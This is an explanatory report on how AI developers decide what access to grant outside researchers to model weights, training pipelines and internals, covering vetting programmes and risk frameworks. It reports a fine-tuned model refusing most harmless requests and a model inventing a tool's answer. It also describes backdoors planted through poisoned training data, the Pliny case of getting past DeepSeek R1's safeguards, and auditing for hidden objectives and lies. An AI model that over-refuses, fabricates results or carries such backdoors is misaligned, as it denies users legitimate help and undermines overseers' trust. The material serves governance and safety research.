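# How organisations decide which outside researchers may use their training pipelines and model weights

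## What outside researchers ask for and why organisations restrict it

In a training run, an organisation passes a very large body of data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers to improve a large AI model's outputs. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. The training pipeline consists of the data, code, computers and procedures that produce the weights. Academics, testing organisations, companies and private individuals ask for access to the weights, the pipeline or both. The organisation that trains the model has to decide who gets access, to what, and on what terms.

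Outside researchers work on an organisation's models or training systems without being its employees. They may need read access, which is permission to inspect them, or write access, which is permission to change them. Read access can expose secrets, which is the main concern of proprietary laboratories, since they sell the use of their models and keep the weights to themselves. Open projects publish their weights and have much less to hide, so they worry mainly about harmful changes made through write access.

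### One training run, from data to release

Few organisations publicly describe a whole training run, but the Swiss project Apertus does. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from two universities, the national supercomputing centre and several partner institutions trained two language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, starting from an earlier version of each.

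The run starts with training data, which consists of text, images and audio. The team split it into small units called tokens, about 4 trillion for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. An outsider with read access to the data can find out what went into the model, and so whether a good test score reflects ability or test answers in the training data. An outsider with write access can add, drop or reweight documents. Since much training data comes from the public web, anyone who publishes a page may have a small amount of write access without applying for it.

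Researchers also ask for the training code and the settings for the run, which together form the recipe. Organisations restrict access to it because a competitor who reads the recipe can use its methods without having the weights, and anyone who can change it can alter everything later in the pipeline.

The code runs on a computing cluster, a large number of machines connected to work as one. The larger Apertus model occupied 512 machines of Alps, a public supercomputer that unrelated scientific projects also use. An account on a cluster can give access to data, code and half-finished models at once, and one project's mistake can affect other users. When the Apertus team collected images from across the web, its downloads unintentionally and repeatedly contacted addresses on security blacklists. Internet providers eventually blacklisted an outgoing address that the project shared with other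 users of Alps, and the team paused the downloads until it had built a better filter.

During the run, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate stages. Researchers value them because a series of checkpoints shows when in training a behaviour forms. Checkpoints are also portable. A full checkpoint of the larger model takes up about 1.2 terabytes, but most of that is data for resuming the run. The weights alone take up 132 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive.

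The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples that shapes how the model answers. In the smaller Apertus model, the last stages of fine-tuning raised the refusal rate on a test of mostly harmless requests from 3.6 to 81.5 per cent, and the team lists this excess caution among the model's limitations. So an outsider who can edit the fine-tuning data can greatly change how a model behaves without changing the trillions of tokens used in earlier training.

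Before releasing Apertus, the team gave outside evaluators early copies, including versions with the refusal behaviour removed, because anyone who downloads the weights could remove it too. It then published the models as a gated release, which means people can download the weights only after applying or accepting terms. The Apertus gate is light, recording users' agreement to an acceptable-use policy and giving the team a way to send them updates.

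People who download released weights can change their own copy as they please without affecting anyone else's, but people with write access to the training pipeline can change the model that everybody receives. Those running an open project can therefore allow downloads freely while being very careful about who gets write access.

### Who asks

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) splits an access decision into which component can be accessed, with what permissions, and by which group. The groups differ mostly in why they want access.

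Academics can answer some questions about a model with black-box access, which shows only its outputs. Other questions require grey-box access, where the researcher can see or change some of the internals, or white-box access, where the researcher can see all of them, including the weights. Access to the training data can matter as much as access to the model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published the data and checkpoints from every stage of development of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which lets other researchers trace a model's reasoning back to the documents it came from.

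An evaluator tests a developer's claims about its own model, so it also needs evidence about the developer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed a 2025 report on sabotage risk written by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For that review, METR received the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within a laboratory and has access to some of its internal systems and staff.

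A fellow receives funding, and often supervision, from a laboratory without joining its staff. The laboratory chose the fellow and can stop the funding, so the fellow probably starts with more of the laboratory's trust and less independence than an evaluator.

Volunteers who write training code for an open project need almost nothing secret, but they do need a maintainer to accept their work. A maintainer is a member of the project who is allowed to approve changes or start runs on its computers.

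Strangers who lend computers to a decentralised training run are the most unusual case. In these runs, machines with many different owners train one model together. Each machine has to receive data and some or all of the weights, and send back the changes it has calculated. Lenders therefore get both read and write access to the model, possibly before anyone has asked their names.

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, considers an even wider group, including grant-makers, forecasters and people who build defences against cyberattacks. Many of them want to use the strongest models to do research work and have no interest in studying the models themselves. A reply to the post points out that people who study models have a much greater need to fine-tune them and see their internals.

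### Secrecy and integrity

A developer cannot recall a copied model. Kembery and colleagues note that once people can download a model, it can spread worldwide and indefinitely, and the developer can no longer see who uses it or for what. A company could also lose its investment, which for closed models runs to hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The case for secrecy rests on how large and permanent the loss would be, not on a record of thefts. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although a company that lost its weights might not notice or might not tell anyone.

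Loss of integrity means someone has altered the data, code or weights without authority. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. One form of subversion is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen phrase. Ordinary performance tests tend to catch sabotage. Subversion is harder to find because training spreads the change through the weights, leaving no malicious line of code for security tools to flag.

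Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. They take this to suggest that a small number would be enough for a model of any size, but this is an extrapolation, because the largest models have far more than 13 billion weights. They also cite a case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on it, and users could then get round the model's safeguards. Pliny co-wrote the account that is the source for this, so it deserves some caution. Both examples involve only supplying data, and someone with write access to a training pipeline would have more ways to compromise a model.

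The concerns of proprietary laboratories and open projects partly overlap. Proprietary laboratories also have good reason to worry about tampering, and Apertus, an open project, keeps the detailed criteria of its manual safety tests private because they could help a malicious user.

### What refusal costs

An organisation could avoid most of these dangers by admitting no outside researchers. The public would then have only the developer's word for its safety claims. Without the documents and interviews that METR obtained, for instance, readers of Anthropic's risk report would have had to take the redacted parts on trust.

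Research would also be limited to the staff of a few companies. *Model access for third-parties* forecasts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and that this lag will hurt outsiders more as progress speeds up. The forecast depends on contested assumptions about acceleration. Kembery and colleagues assume less. They argue that if today's models are fairly safe and later ones may not be, now is a good time to do safety research, and access rules that delay it waste that time.

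The contributions lost by restricting access are easier to observe. A month before the release of Apertus 1.5, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tried out the weights. OnPrem.ai traced a fault that internal testing had missed, in which the larger model could continue past a completed request to an outside tool and make up the tool's answer. Infomaniak wrote code that speeds up the handling of images and audio. The code was useful but needed review, because the Apertus team found that processing several files in one batch changed how the model received them.

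Organisations therefore restrict access, starting with vetting, which checks an applicant's identity, affiliation, record and interests before access begins. Under the rule of least privilege, a person gets only the permissions the task requires, for only as long as it requires them. Organisations can also use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that runs code on data the machine's operator cannot read. In principle, this lets an organisation place weights on a machine it does not own.

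Organisations can also adjust access over time. Probationary access starts with a limited period under close review, after which the organisation widens, keeps or ends the access. Under graduated trust, access widens in steps as a person or organisation builds a record. A project with too many contributors to know personally may use a reputation system, which combines many observations or recommendations into a score or status for each contributor. A typical weakness of these systems is the Sybil attack, in which one person uses many false identities to gain influence.

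### A short history

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It published four versions of increasing size over nine months, ending in November with the full model, which has 1.5 billion weights. Under this staged release, everyone got each version at the same time, except for a few research partners who had early access to the larger ones.

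Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) set out a different approach, in which the developer keeps the model on its own machines and lets outsiders interact with it under controls. Kembery and colleagues count this among the academic proposals that later shaped policy debate. Meta instead sent out the weights, but only to researchers who applied. It did this with the largest of its OPT models in May 2022 and with LLaMA in February 2023. Copies of LLaMA were circulating online within about a week.

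In October 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to Anthropic's internal systems. Even they cannot see the model's architecture, the design of the network that the weights fill in.

### Between open and proprietary

Openness is a matter of degree, and an organisation can set it separately for data, code, weights and participation. Apertus and Olmo 3 publish their data, code and weights. Open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 come without their training data. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) accompanies a release that includes weights for 16 models but only recipes and results for another 48 runs, so anyone who wants those 48 models must train them again.

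The cost of retraining depends on the model. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation, to produce their 32-billion-weight reasoning model, and they put the cost at $2.75 million. Few academics could afford to repeat that, even with the recipe. Published weights can also be too expensive to use. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between whether a component is available and whether people can use it in practice. They calculate that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, even in compressed form, takes at least eight high-end processors, at a cost of about $200,000.

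Data is the most disputed component. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains definitions of open software, accepts a model as open source if its makers document the data they cannot share. Stricter European proposals require that others be allowed to redistribute every token of the training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model that meets the looser standard. Soofi S would presumably fail the stricter one because its training data include a commercially licensed corpus.

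Participation gets less attention in these definitions. Xu and colleagues list five axes of openness: weights, data, code, recipes and values (the published principles that guide the models' behaviour). They do not list participation, although the project does collect findings and code from outside contributors. Anyone who accepts the terms can download the Apertus weights, but researchers must be granted an account on Alps to start a training job there.

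## Setting the amount of access: what the research needs and what could go wrong

A copy of the weights is the simplest thing for a researcher to ask for, since it makes almost any experiment on a model possible, but the organisation cannot take it back. Many kinds of access give a researcher more than an ordinary chat window but less than a copy of the weights, so the organisation should first find out which of them the research needs.

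### The kinds of access

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) sort the ways researchers use language models into five kinds of access.

Sampling means sending prompts to a model and collecting its replies, usually with a program that can send thousands. A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and software turns these logits into probabilities. A researcher who sees the probabilities can tell how close the model came to answering differently, which the reply alone does not show.

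Fine-tuning access lets the researcher choose the training examples. A more flexible form also lets them supply the loss function, which is the formula whose value training is meant to reduce.

Inspection means reading the model's internals. These include the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes in a series of stages, called layers, as it processes a particular prompt. Modification means changing the internals while the model runs. For instance, a researcher can test whether part of the model contributed to an answer by setting that part's activations to zero and seeing whether the answer changes.

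Bucknall and Trager call the last kind "meta" access. It covers information about the model, such as its training data, and access to related versions, such as checkpoints and families of models that differ only in size or amount of fine-tuning.

An organisation can grant these permissions separately, even where they seem to belong together. For example, a researcher can switch off part of a model without seeing the values it held. A researcher can also train a probe, a small program that learns to predict something about a model from its activations, without seeing the activations. The developer would run the training on its own machines and return the result.

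Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers on AI safety to see what kinds of model access researchers use in practice. Nearly all involved sampling. Almost three-quarters of the papers on alignment, which tries to make models behave as their users want, also involved fine-tuning. Papers on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works inside, relied most on inspecting and modifying internals. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied solely on an API, the interface through which outside software sends prompts to a model. Access also varied with where researchers worked. Company researchers wrote 37 of the papers and used their employer's models in 26 of them, while only one of the 18 academic papers used a model that its researchers or their institution had built.

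Published papers show only the access that researchers managed to get, so Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of them, all academics, said they often chose projects based on the access they had, and one described "entire projects" that a laboratory had passed over for this reason. Eight complained that they knew too little about the models they were testing. In one published case, a researcher attributed a model's behaviour to a kind of fine-tuning, then learned that the model had never received it. Other interviewees said that researchers could still answer many questions about behaviour with prompts alone.

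Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a "research API" for sufficiently trusted researchers. It would offer more information about each model, logits, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, families of related models, and old versions that stay available after newer ones come out, but not a copy of the weights.

### When prompts are not enough

Stephen Casper and colleagues make the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). One of their concerns is that testers can try only a limited number of prompts, which they choose according to what they expect to find. Suppose a backdoor responds to one sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, and a tester who tried a million a day would need more than 300,000 years to try them all.

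Casper and colleagues also argue that a tester who sees only prompts and replies may misidentify which feature of a prompt caused an answer. With white-box access, the tester can examine the model's computation. The tester can also search for harmful behaviour more efficiently than by guessing, using gradients, which show how small changes to the model's numbers would change its performance. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access too, meaning information about how the developer designed, trained and safeguarded the model.

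This argument is strong for behaviour that is rare or hidden, but weaker for audits of a model's average behaviour, where a large sample of replies may be enough. It also doesn't justify handing out weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could use many white-box methods through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

### Measuring what deeper access adds

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) quantified these needs by using probes to simulate auditors. They varied how much of the model each probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it had to learn from, and how large it was. They ran each combination 64 times, on three kinds of audit.

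In the fairness audit, the probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models for this. Deeper access reduced the error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes. This makes sense because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs alone, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

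Access mattered much more when the developer might cheat. In an audit of another 1,500 small models, the simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect this. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes given only the model's final prediction scored about 0.50, however many queries they had. On average, access to the logit raised the score by 0.08, the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer in between added almost nothing.

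The remaining audit is the most relevant to large laboratories, because it used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The probe was used to detect whether a reply was a lie. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More data partly made up for missing access. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the layers, probes scored 0.90, just below the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98.

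These scores fell sharply when the probes were tested on kinds of lie missing from their training data. With full access and the most data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, where a model under pressure gives a different answer from its usual one, deeper access made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra detail led the probes to fit the lies in their training examples too closely. An auditor in that position would probably gain more from a wider range of examples than from further access.

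The results don't establish how much access auditors need in general. Two of the audits used tiny models that took only five numbers as input. The scores at each level of access also depend on the probes used, and a better method might find more in the deeper layers. The study did not test access to weights or training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game, run by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team with only API access did not. That supports Casper and colleagues, but it was a single game, and it can't separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data.

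The evidence suggests that black-box access is often enough to measure average behaviour. It is much less reliable for finding hidden behaviour, explaining why a model does something, or checking whether the developer has supplied genuine answers.

### Three levels of access

Evaluators need background information and time as well as access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines all three in three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

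| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and replies, the model's written reasoning, checkpoints, versions without safety training, and the option to switch off safety filters | Topics included in and left out of the training data, the standing instructions given to the model, a list of safeguards, filter performance, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
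| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, control over sampling, and the safety filters' responses | Settings for the model's tools and data sources, and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, and direct access to safety filters | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

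Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. AL3 might suit a model with an even larger jump in capability and whose release depends on the evaluation.

The levels are partly aspirational. The figure of 20 business days comes from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model, but Charnock and colleagues thought companies could feasibly provide AL2.

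The other kinds of access are less useful when time is short. An evaluator with one week will struggle to read full internal test reports, let alone design new tests around them. Deeper access can save some time, because token probabilities give a steadier estimate from fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access cannot generally replace another. Even with the whole training dataset, an evaluator would find some backdoors very hard to detect through prompts alone. The lie-detection results fit this view, since thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for one missing layer. The fairness results are an exception, so a developer who refuses deep access for a fairness audit could reasonably offer more queries instead.

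### The risks of each kind of access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consider the decision from a security perspective in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The report draws on three online workshops in late 2025 and on consultations. These involved 39 experts in total, including AI laboratory staff, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists. Google, which develops closed models, funded the project. The report covers only closed models, so its ratings do not apply directly to open projects.

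The taskforce distinguished several ways in which access can go wrong:

- Model theft means getting a working copy of the model. A thief can copy the weights or use distillation, which trains a new model on the replies of the old one.
- Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation means altering the model itself, for example by poisoning its data, adding a backdoor or removing safety controls.
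- A jailbreak or safety bypass gets an unaltered model to ignore its safeguards.
- Accidental exposure is a leak caused by a mistake.
- Credential compromise means that an attacker obtains an outside researcher's login.
- Access persistence means that access stays active after the agreed period and someone exploits it.

Hurel and colleagues rate weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real-world harm, alongside the other risks, although they treat it as something that can result from them.

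Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and that an attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means that the access helps significantly but is not the main mechanism. A low rating means that its contribution is indirect or limited. These are the ratings for five kinds of access:

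| Risk | Query access | Reading internals | Writing to internals | Training data | Computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | N/A | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | N/A | High | Low |
| Model manipulation | N/A | N/A | High | Medium | Medium |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
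| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access persistence | Medium | N/A | High | N/A | High |

The full matrix has eight kinds of access, although Hurel and colleagues count six in their summary and seven elsewhere. The matrix has eight rather than seven because it rates training data and evaluation data separately.

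Hurel and colleagues rank write access as the riskiest kind, with the most high ratings for risk. Someone who can write to a model's internals can make lasting changes that affect everyone who uses it afterwards, whereas a jailbreak leaves the model unchanged and its effect ends with the session. They could remove safety features or add a backdoor for later use, and keep making changes for as long as they had access.

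The category is broad, however, and includes changing activations during a single experiment, fine-tuning the model and altering its safety controls. A researcher who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers could still produce a dangerous version, but other users would never receive it. An organisation can therefore remove much of the danger by keeping experimental copies separate from the model it releases.

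The ratings are experts' judgements and are not based on how often attacks happen. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes telling existing threats from potential ones as a major challenge for the group. Many of the report's examples, such as the theft of login tokens from a company that supplied a sales chatbot, did not involve third-party evaluation.

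A "not applicable" in the matrix does not mean the risk is zero. Access persistence, for instance, has no rating for reading internals, but Hurel and colleagues write that it makes threats worse for every type of access. A single column is also not a complete risk assessment, because a researcher with write access can usually send prompts too, and the organisation has to consider the risks of both.

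The ratings' main limitation is that they measure only how far a kind of access would help an attacker. An organisation also needs to estimate how likely the applicant is to leak or misuse that access, and how much damage would follow. The report lists security controls for every risk in the table except model manipulation. These controls can make leaks or misuse less likely, but the organisation still has to weigh the remaining risk against the value of the research.

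### One request worked through

Suppose a university researcher asks a laboratory for the weights of its proprietary language model in order to study the model's activations. The laboratory should first ask what the researcher hopes to learn. If the question is whether the activations can be used to detect when the model is lying, the researcher needs the weights only to compute the activations, and the laboratory can do that on its own machines.

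The laboratory can then consider access in steps, beginning with the least. A further step is worth granting if the value it adds is greater than the expected loss it adds:

added value > added probability of harm × size of the harm

The figures below are invented, but the values follow the pattern Goyal and colleagues found, in which one layer provided most of the benefit. "Value" means what the extra knowledge or the researcher's saved time is worth to the people deciding.

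| Step | Added value | Added chance of a leak | Harm from the leak | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory runs the researcher's probes on one layer and returns only the scores | $300,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $5,000 |
| The researcher receives activations from every layer | $20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | $50,000 |
| The researcher receives a copy of the weights | $20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | $500,000 |

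All three steps start from a researcher who can already see replies and token probabilities. On these figures, the laboratory should run the probes itself and give no further access. This would take staff time, but the benefit exceeds the risk by a wide enough margin to justify it. A copy of the weights would save the researcher some trouble but add almost nothing to the answer, since the activations are the same whoever computes them.

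No one has reliable figures for the chance of a leak, so it is more useful to ask how low that chance would have to be to justify access. With these values, the laboratory should hand over the weights only if doing so added less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of a leak. For the activations, the threshold is 1 in 2,500, and better security might bring the chance below that.

A laboratory could also compromise between returning scores and handing over all the activations by giving the researcher averaged and compressed activations. In the lie-detection study, Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over a reply and compressed them to 256 numbers, and the probes still worked well on familiar lies. Sharing activations in this form would presumably hide some details of the model's design, although Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can sometimes work out such details from token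 probabilities alone.

The amount of access needed depends on the research question. Mistral, one of the four language models in the study, did benefit from deeper layers. If early results here showed the same benefit, the researcher would have a good reason to ask for more layers. To test whether certain activations cause the model to lie, the researcher would need permission to change them during a run, not only read them. The laboratory could allow this without letting anyone alter the stored weights.

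The sum is also very different for an open project, since its weights are already public and one more copy adds almost no risk.

A laboratory may also misjudge how much access to give because it counts mainly its own gains and losses. Much of the benefit from safety research goes to the public, so the laboratory could be too restrictive. It could also be too generous, because the public could bear much of the damage from a stolen model. Insofar as the aim is to serve the public, the laboratory should count the public's gains and losses as well as its own.

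### Research without a fixed question

One objection to minimum access is that researchers do not always know what they are looking for. If they have to justify each permission in advance, they can look only where someone already expects to find something. Unexpected results would become rarer, and nobody would notice, because there is no record of what researchers would have found. The abandoned projects that academics described to Bucknall and Trager give this worry some support.

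Goyal and colleagues' work also supports this. They could show that one layer was usually enough to detect lies only because they had access to many layers. They also found that the layer nearest the input helped to catch manipulated answers but added little to lie detection in most of the models. An organisation that had set the minimum access beforehand could easily have chosen the wrong layer.

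However, Goyal and colleagues did this work on models that they had trained themselves or that anyone could download. Other researchers can also explore open models first and then take a narrower question to a closed one. This approach will not work for behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Seven of the 12 researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 mentioned abilities of that kind.

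For exploratory work on closed models, it makes more sense to set the minimum access for a whole research programme than for each experiment. A laboratory could let a researcher run any probe on any layer for three months, as long as the activations stayed on its machines. In the calculation above, the added value would include the chance of an unexpected finding multiplied by what it might be worth. That could justify access to every layer, but rarely a copy of the weights, because the researcher could make most of the same discoveries on the laboratory's machines.

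A copy does offer independence, which is harder to replace. A researcher who relies on the developer to run every experiment has to trust the results, and the developer can watch the work or stop it. This matters most for evaluators, whose findings may embarrass the developer. The manipulation audit showed that an evaluator who sees only final predictions can detect little if the developer substitutes some of the answers. A developer that wanted a favourable result would also have a reason to define the minimum access too narrowly.

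Hurel and colleagues therefore want evaluators to request only the access their work requires, and developers to make sure that their restrictions still allow a proper evaluation. For this to work, the developer cannot be the only one who decides how much access is enough. An evaluator should be able to argue for more access and, if the developer refuses, say so publicly.

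## Vetting the applicant

The chance that access leads to harm depends on who receives it as well as how much they receive, so once an organisation knows what a piece of research needs, it has to check the applicant. The large AI companies now do this through programmes with published criteria. Most of these programmes give accepted applicants only the model's outputs.

### What the programmes give

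The simplest programmes give researchers API credit, which is prepaid use of a model. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers can apply for up to $1,000 to spend within a year. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a similar scheme for work on AI safety and alignment. Both cover only models the public can already use, and participants must still follow the standard usage policies. Rejected applicants can buy the same access, so selection for these two programmes mostly determines who gets funding.

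Access to unreleased models is more limited. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to build tests for the company's next models or to demonstrate dangerous abilities under controlled conditions. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. Anthropic reserves its unreleased models for a very small number of testing partners outside its credit programme.

Fellowships offer more support but not necessarily more access. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship (OpenAI, 2026), which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, gives fellows no access to internal systems. Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*, a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, lists Anthropic's Fellows programme under mentoring and funding, separately from model access. It also includes one much more generous arrangement, in which Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of the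 non-profit Redwood Research employee-level access.

Companies also run "trusted access" schemes for people they have checked. These schemes relax the limits that normally make the companies' models refuse some requests about hacking or biology. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. OpenAI's equivalent, now called Daybreak, began as a pilot announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. For biologists, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its general models, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate family of specialist models.

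| Programme | Who can apply | What an accepted applicant gets | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at an institution, research non-profits | Up to $1,000 of credit | Outputs of public models |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Safety and alignment researchers | Usually $1,000 of credit | Outputs of public models |
| OpenAI early access (closed) | Safety and security researchers | Use of models before release | Outputs; OpenAI advertised nothing deeper |
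| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Outside researchers, engineers and practitioners | Stipend, mentor, computing and credit | Outputs |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Organisations; individuals in the Defense tier only | Fewer blocks on security work | Outputs |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Organisations; individuals in the lower tier, Blue, only | Fewer refusals, and specialist models in the upper tier, Red | Outputs |
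| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | General models for approved biology work | Outputs |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations and US university laboratories | Specialist biology models | Outputs |

None of these programmes gives researchers a model's weights or lets them see its internals. Some training access is sold to the public. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that any OpenAI customer could fine-tune certain models through the API.

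### Identity and institution

Applicants usually have to prove their identity first. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's cybersecurity scheme need a physical passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Anyone who fills in OpenAI's *Request access* form for GPT-Rosalind also goes through a government ID check.

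These checks catch invented people and help a company recognise someone it has already banned. They also make a Sybil attack harder, because each false identity needs its own convincing documents. But they don't show what an applicant intends to do, and a person with genuine papers can apply on behalf of somebody else. The checks can also go wrong, as when OpenAI found a fault in its verification of individual Daybreak users. It removed access from the affected accounts and invited their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

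The next check is on the institution. OpenAI gives research credit only to non-profits that do research and to people actively affiliated with a university or other research organisation, and it confirms that both the applicant and the institution are legitimate. This check can expose a shell company or a false claim of employment.

A university affiliation can't show how closely anyone supervises the applicant. Students, visitors and professors may all have an address at the same university, so OpenAI does not extend one laboratory's approval for GPT-Rosalind to the rest of the campus. Affiliations also end, and because OpenAI ties research credit to the institution named in the application, a researcher who moves to another university has to apply again.

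### Record and purpose

A research record helps show whether the applicant can do the work. For the Red Team tier, which covers authorised attacks on computer systems, a security firm can offer Anthropic a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, or a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

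A track record is hard for an impostor to fake. However, it is mainly evidence of competence, and a competent person with bad intentions is more dangerous than an incompetent one. It also does not help the company tell an impostor from a beginner, since neither has much of a record. For its fellowship, OpenAI ranks research ability, technical judgement and execution above credentials, which gives beginners a better chance, although they still need references.

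The applicant also states a purpose. OpenAI's biology terms require the research to fit the mission of the applicant's institution.

Applicants can state any purpose they like, and the same work often serves both attack and defence. Finding a flaw in a program, for example, is the first step towards either fixing it or exploiting it. A stated purpose is therefore most useful for comparison with what the applicant later does. Anthropic generally requires members of its cybersecurity scheme to let it retain their data, so that it can look for misuse.

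### Conflicts of interest

An applicant might work for a competitor that hopes to copy the model by distillation, or own shares whose price depends on the findings. A declaration reveals the interests that an applicant is willing to disclose, and company registers and the funding statements in published papers reveal some others. Friendships and hopes of a future job are much harder to discover.

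The companies' published criteria for credit and trusted access barely mention such interests. OpenAI does address one of them for the outside assessors who test its models before release. It explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but an assessor who wants another contract still has a reason to soften criticism.

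### Security and signed terms

An honest applicant with a badly protected account can be as dangerous as a dishonest one, because whoever steals the login gets the access. Anthropic therefore requires more security as access widens. In the Defense tier, users need a second proof of identity to log in, and the organisation must replace its API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the login must also resist phishing, and the organisation can no longer use long-lived keys. The two higher tiers also require company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff.

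Organisations mostly attest that these controls are in place. Anthropic's software can enforce some of them by keeping a workspace switched off until its settings comply, but it can't verify that a firm carried out its background checks.

OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to register a physical security key, and it verifies signed information from the key about which model of key it is. A passkey stored on a phone does not count. The requirement makes it much harder for a thief to use the account from elsewhere, but it doesn't stop the owner from misusing the account or lending someone the key.

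The signed terms establish what the applicant may do and who pays if something goes wrong, but they do not detect anything by themselves. Under OpenAI's biology terms, the institution warrants that its application is accurate, promises to report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and covers the cost of third-party claims if someone breaks the terms using its access. That liability gives an institution with money to lose a strong reason to supervise its staff, but the prospect of breaching a contract is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

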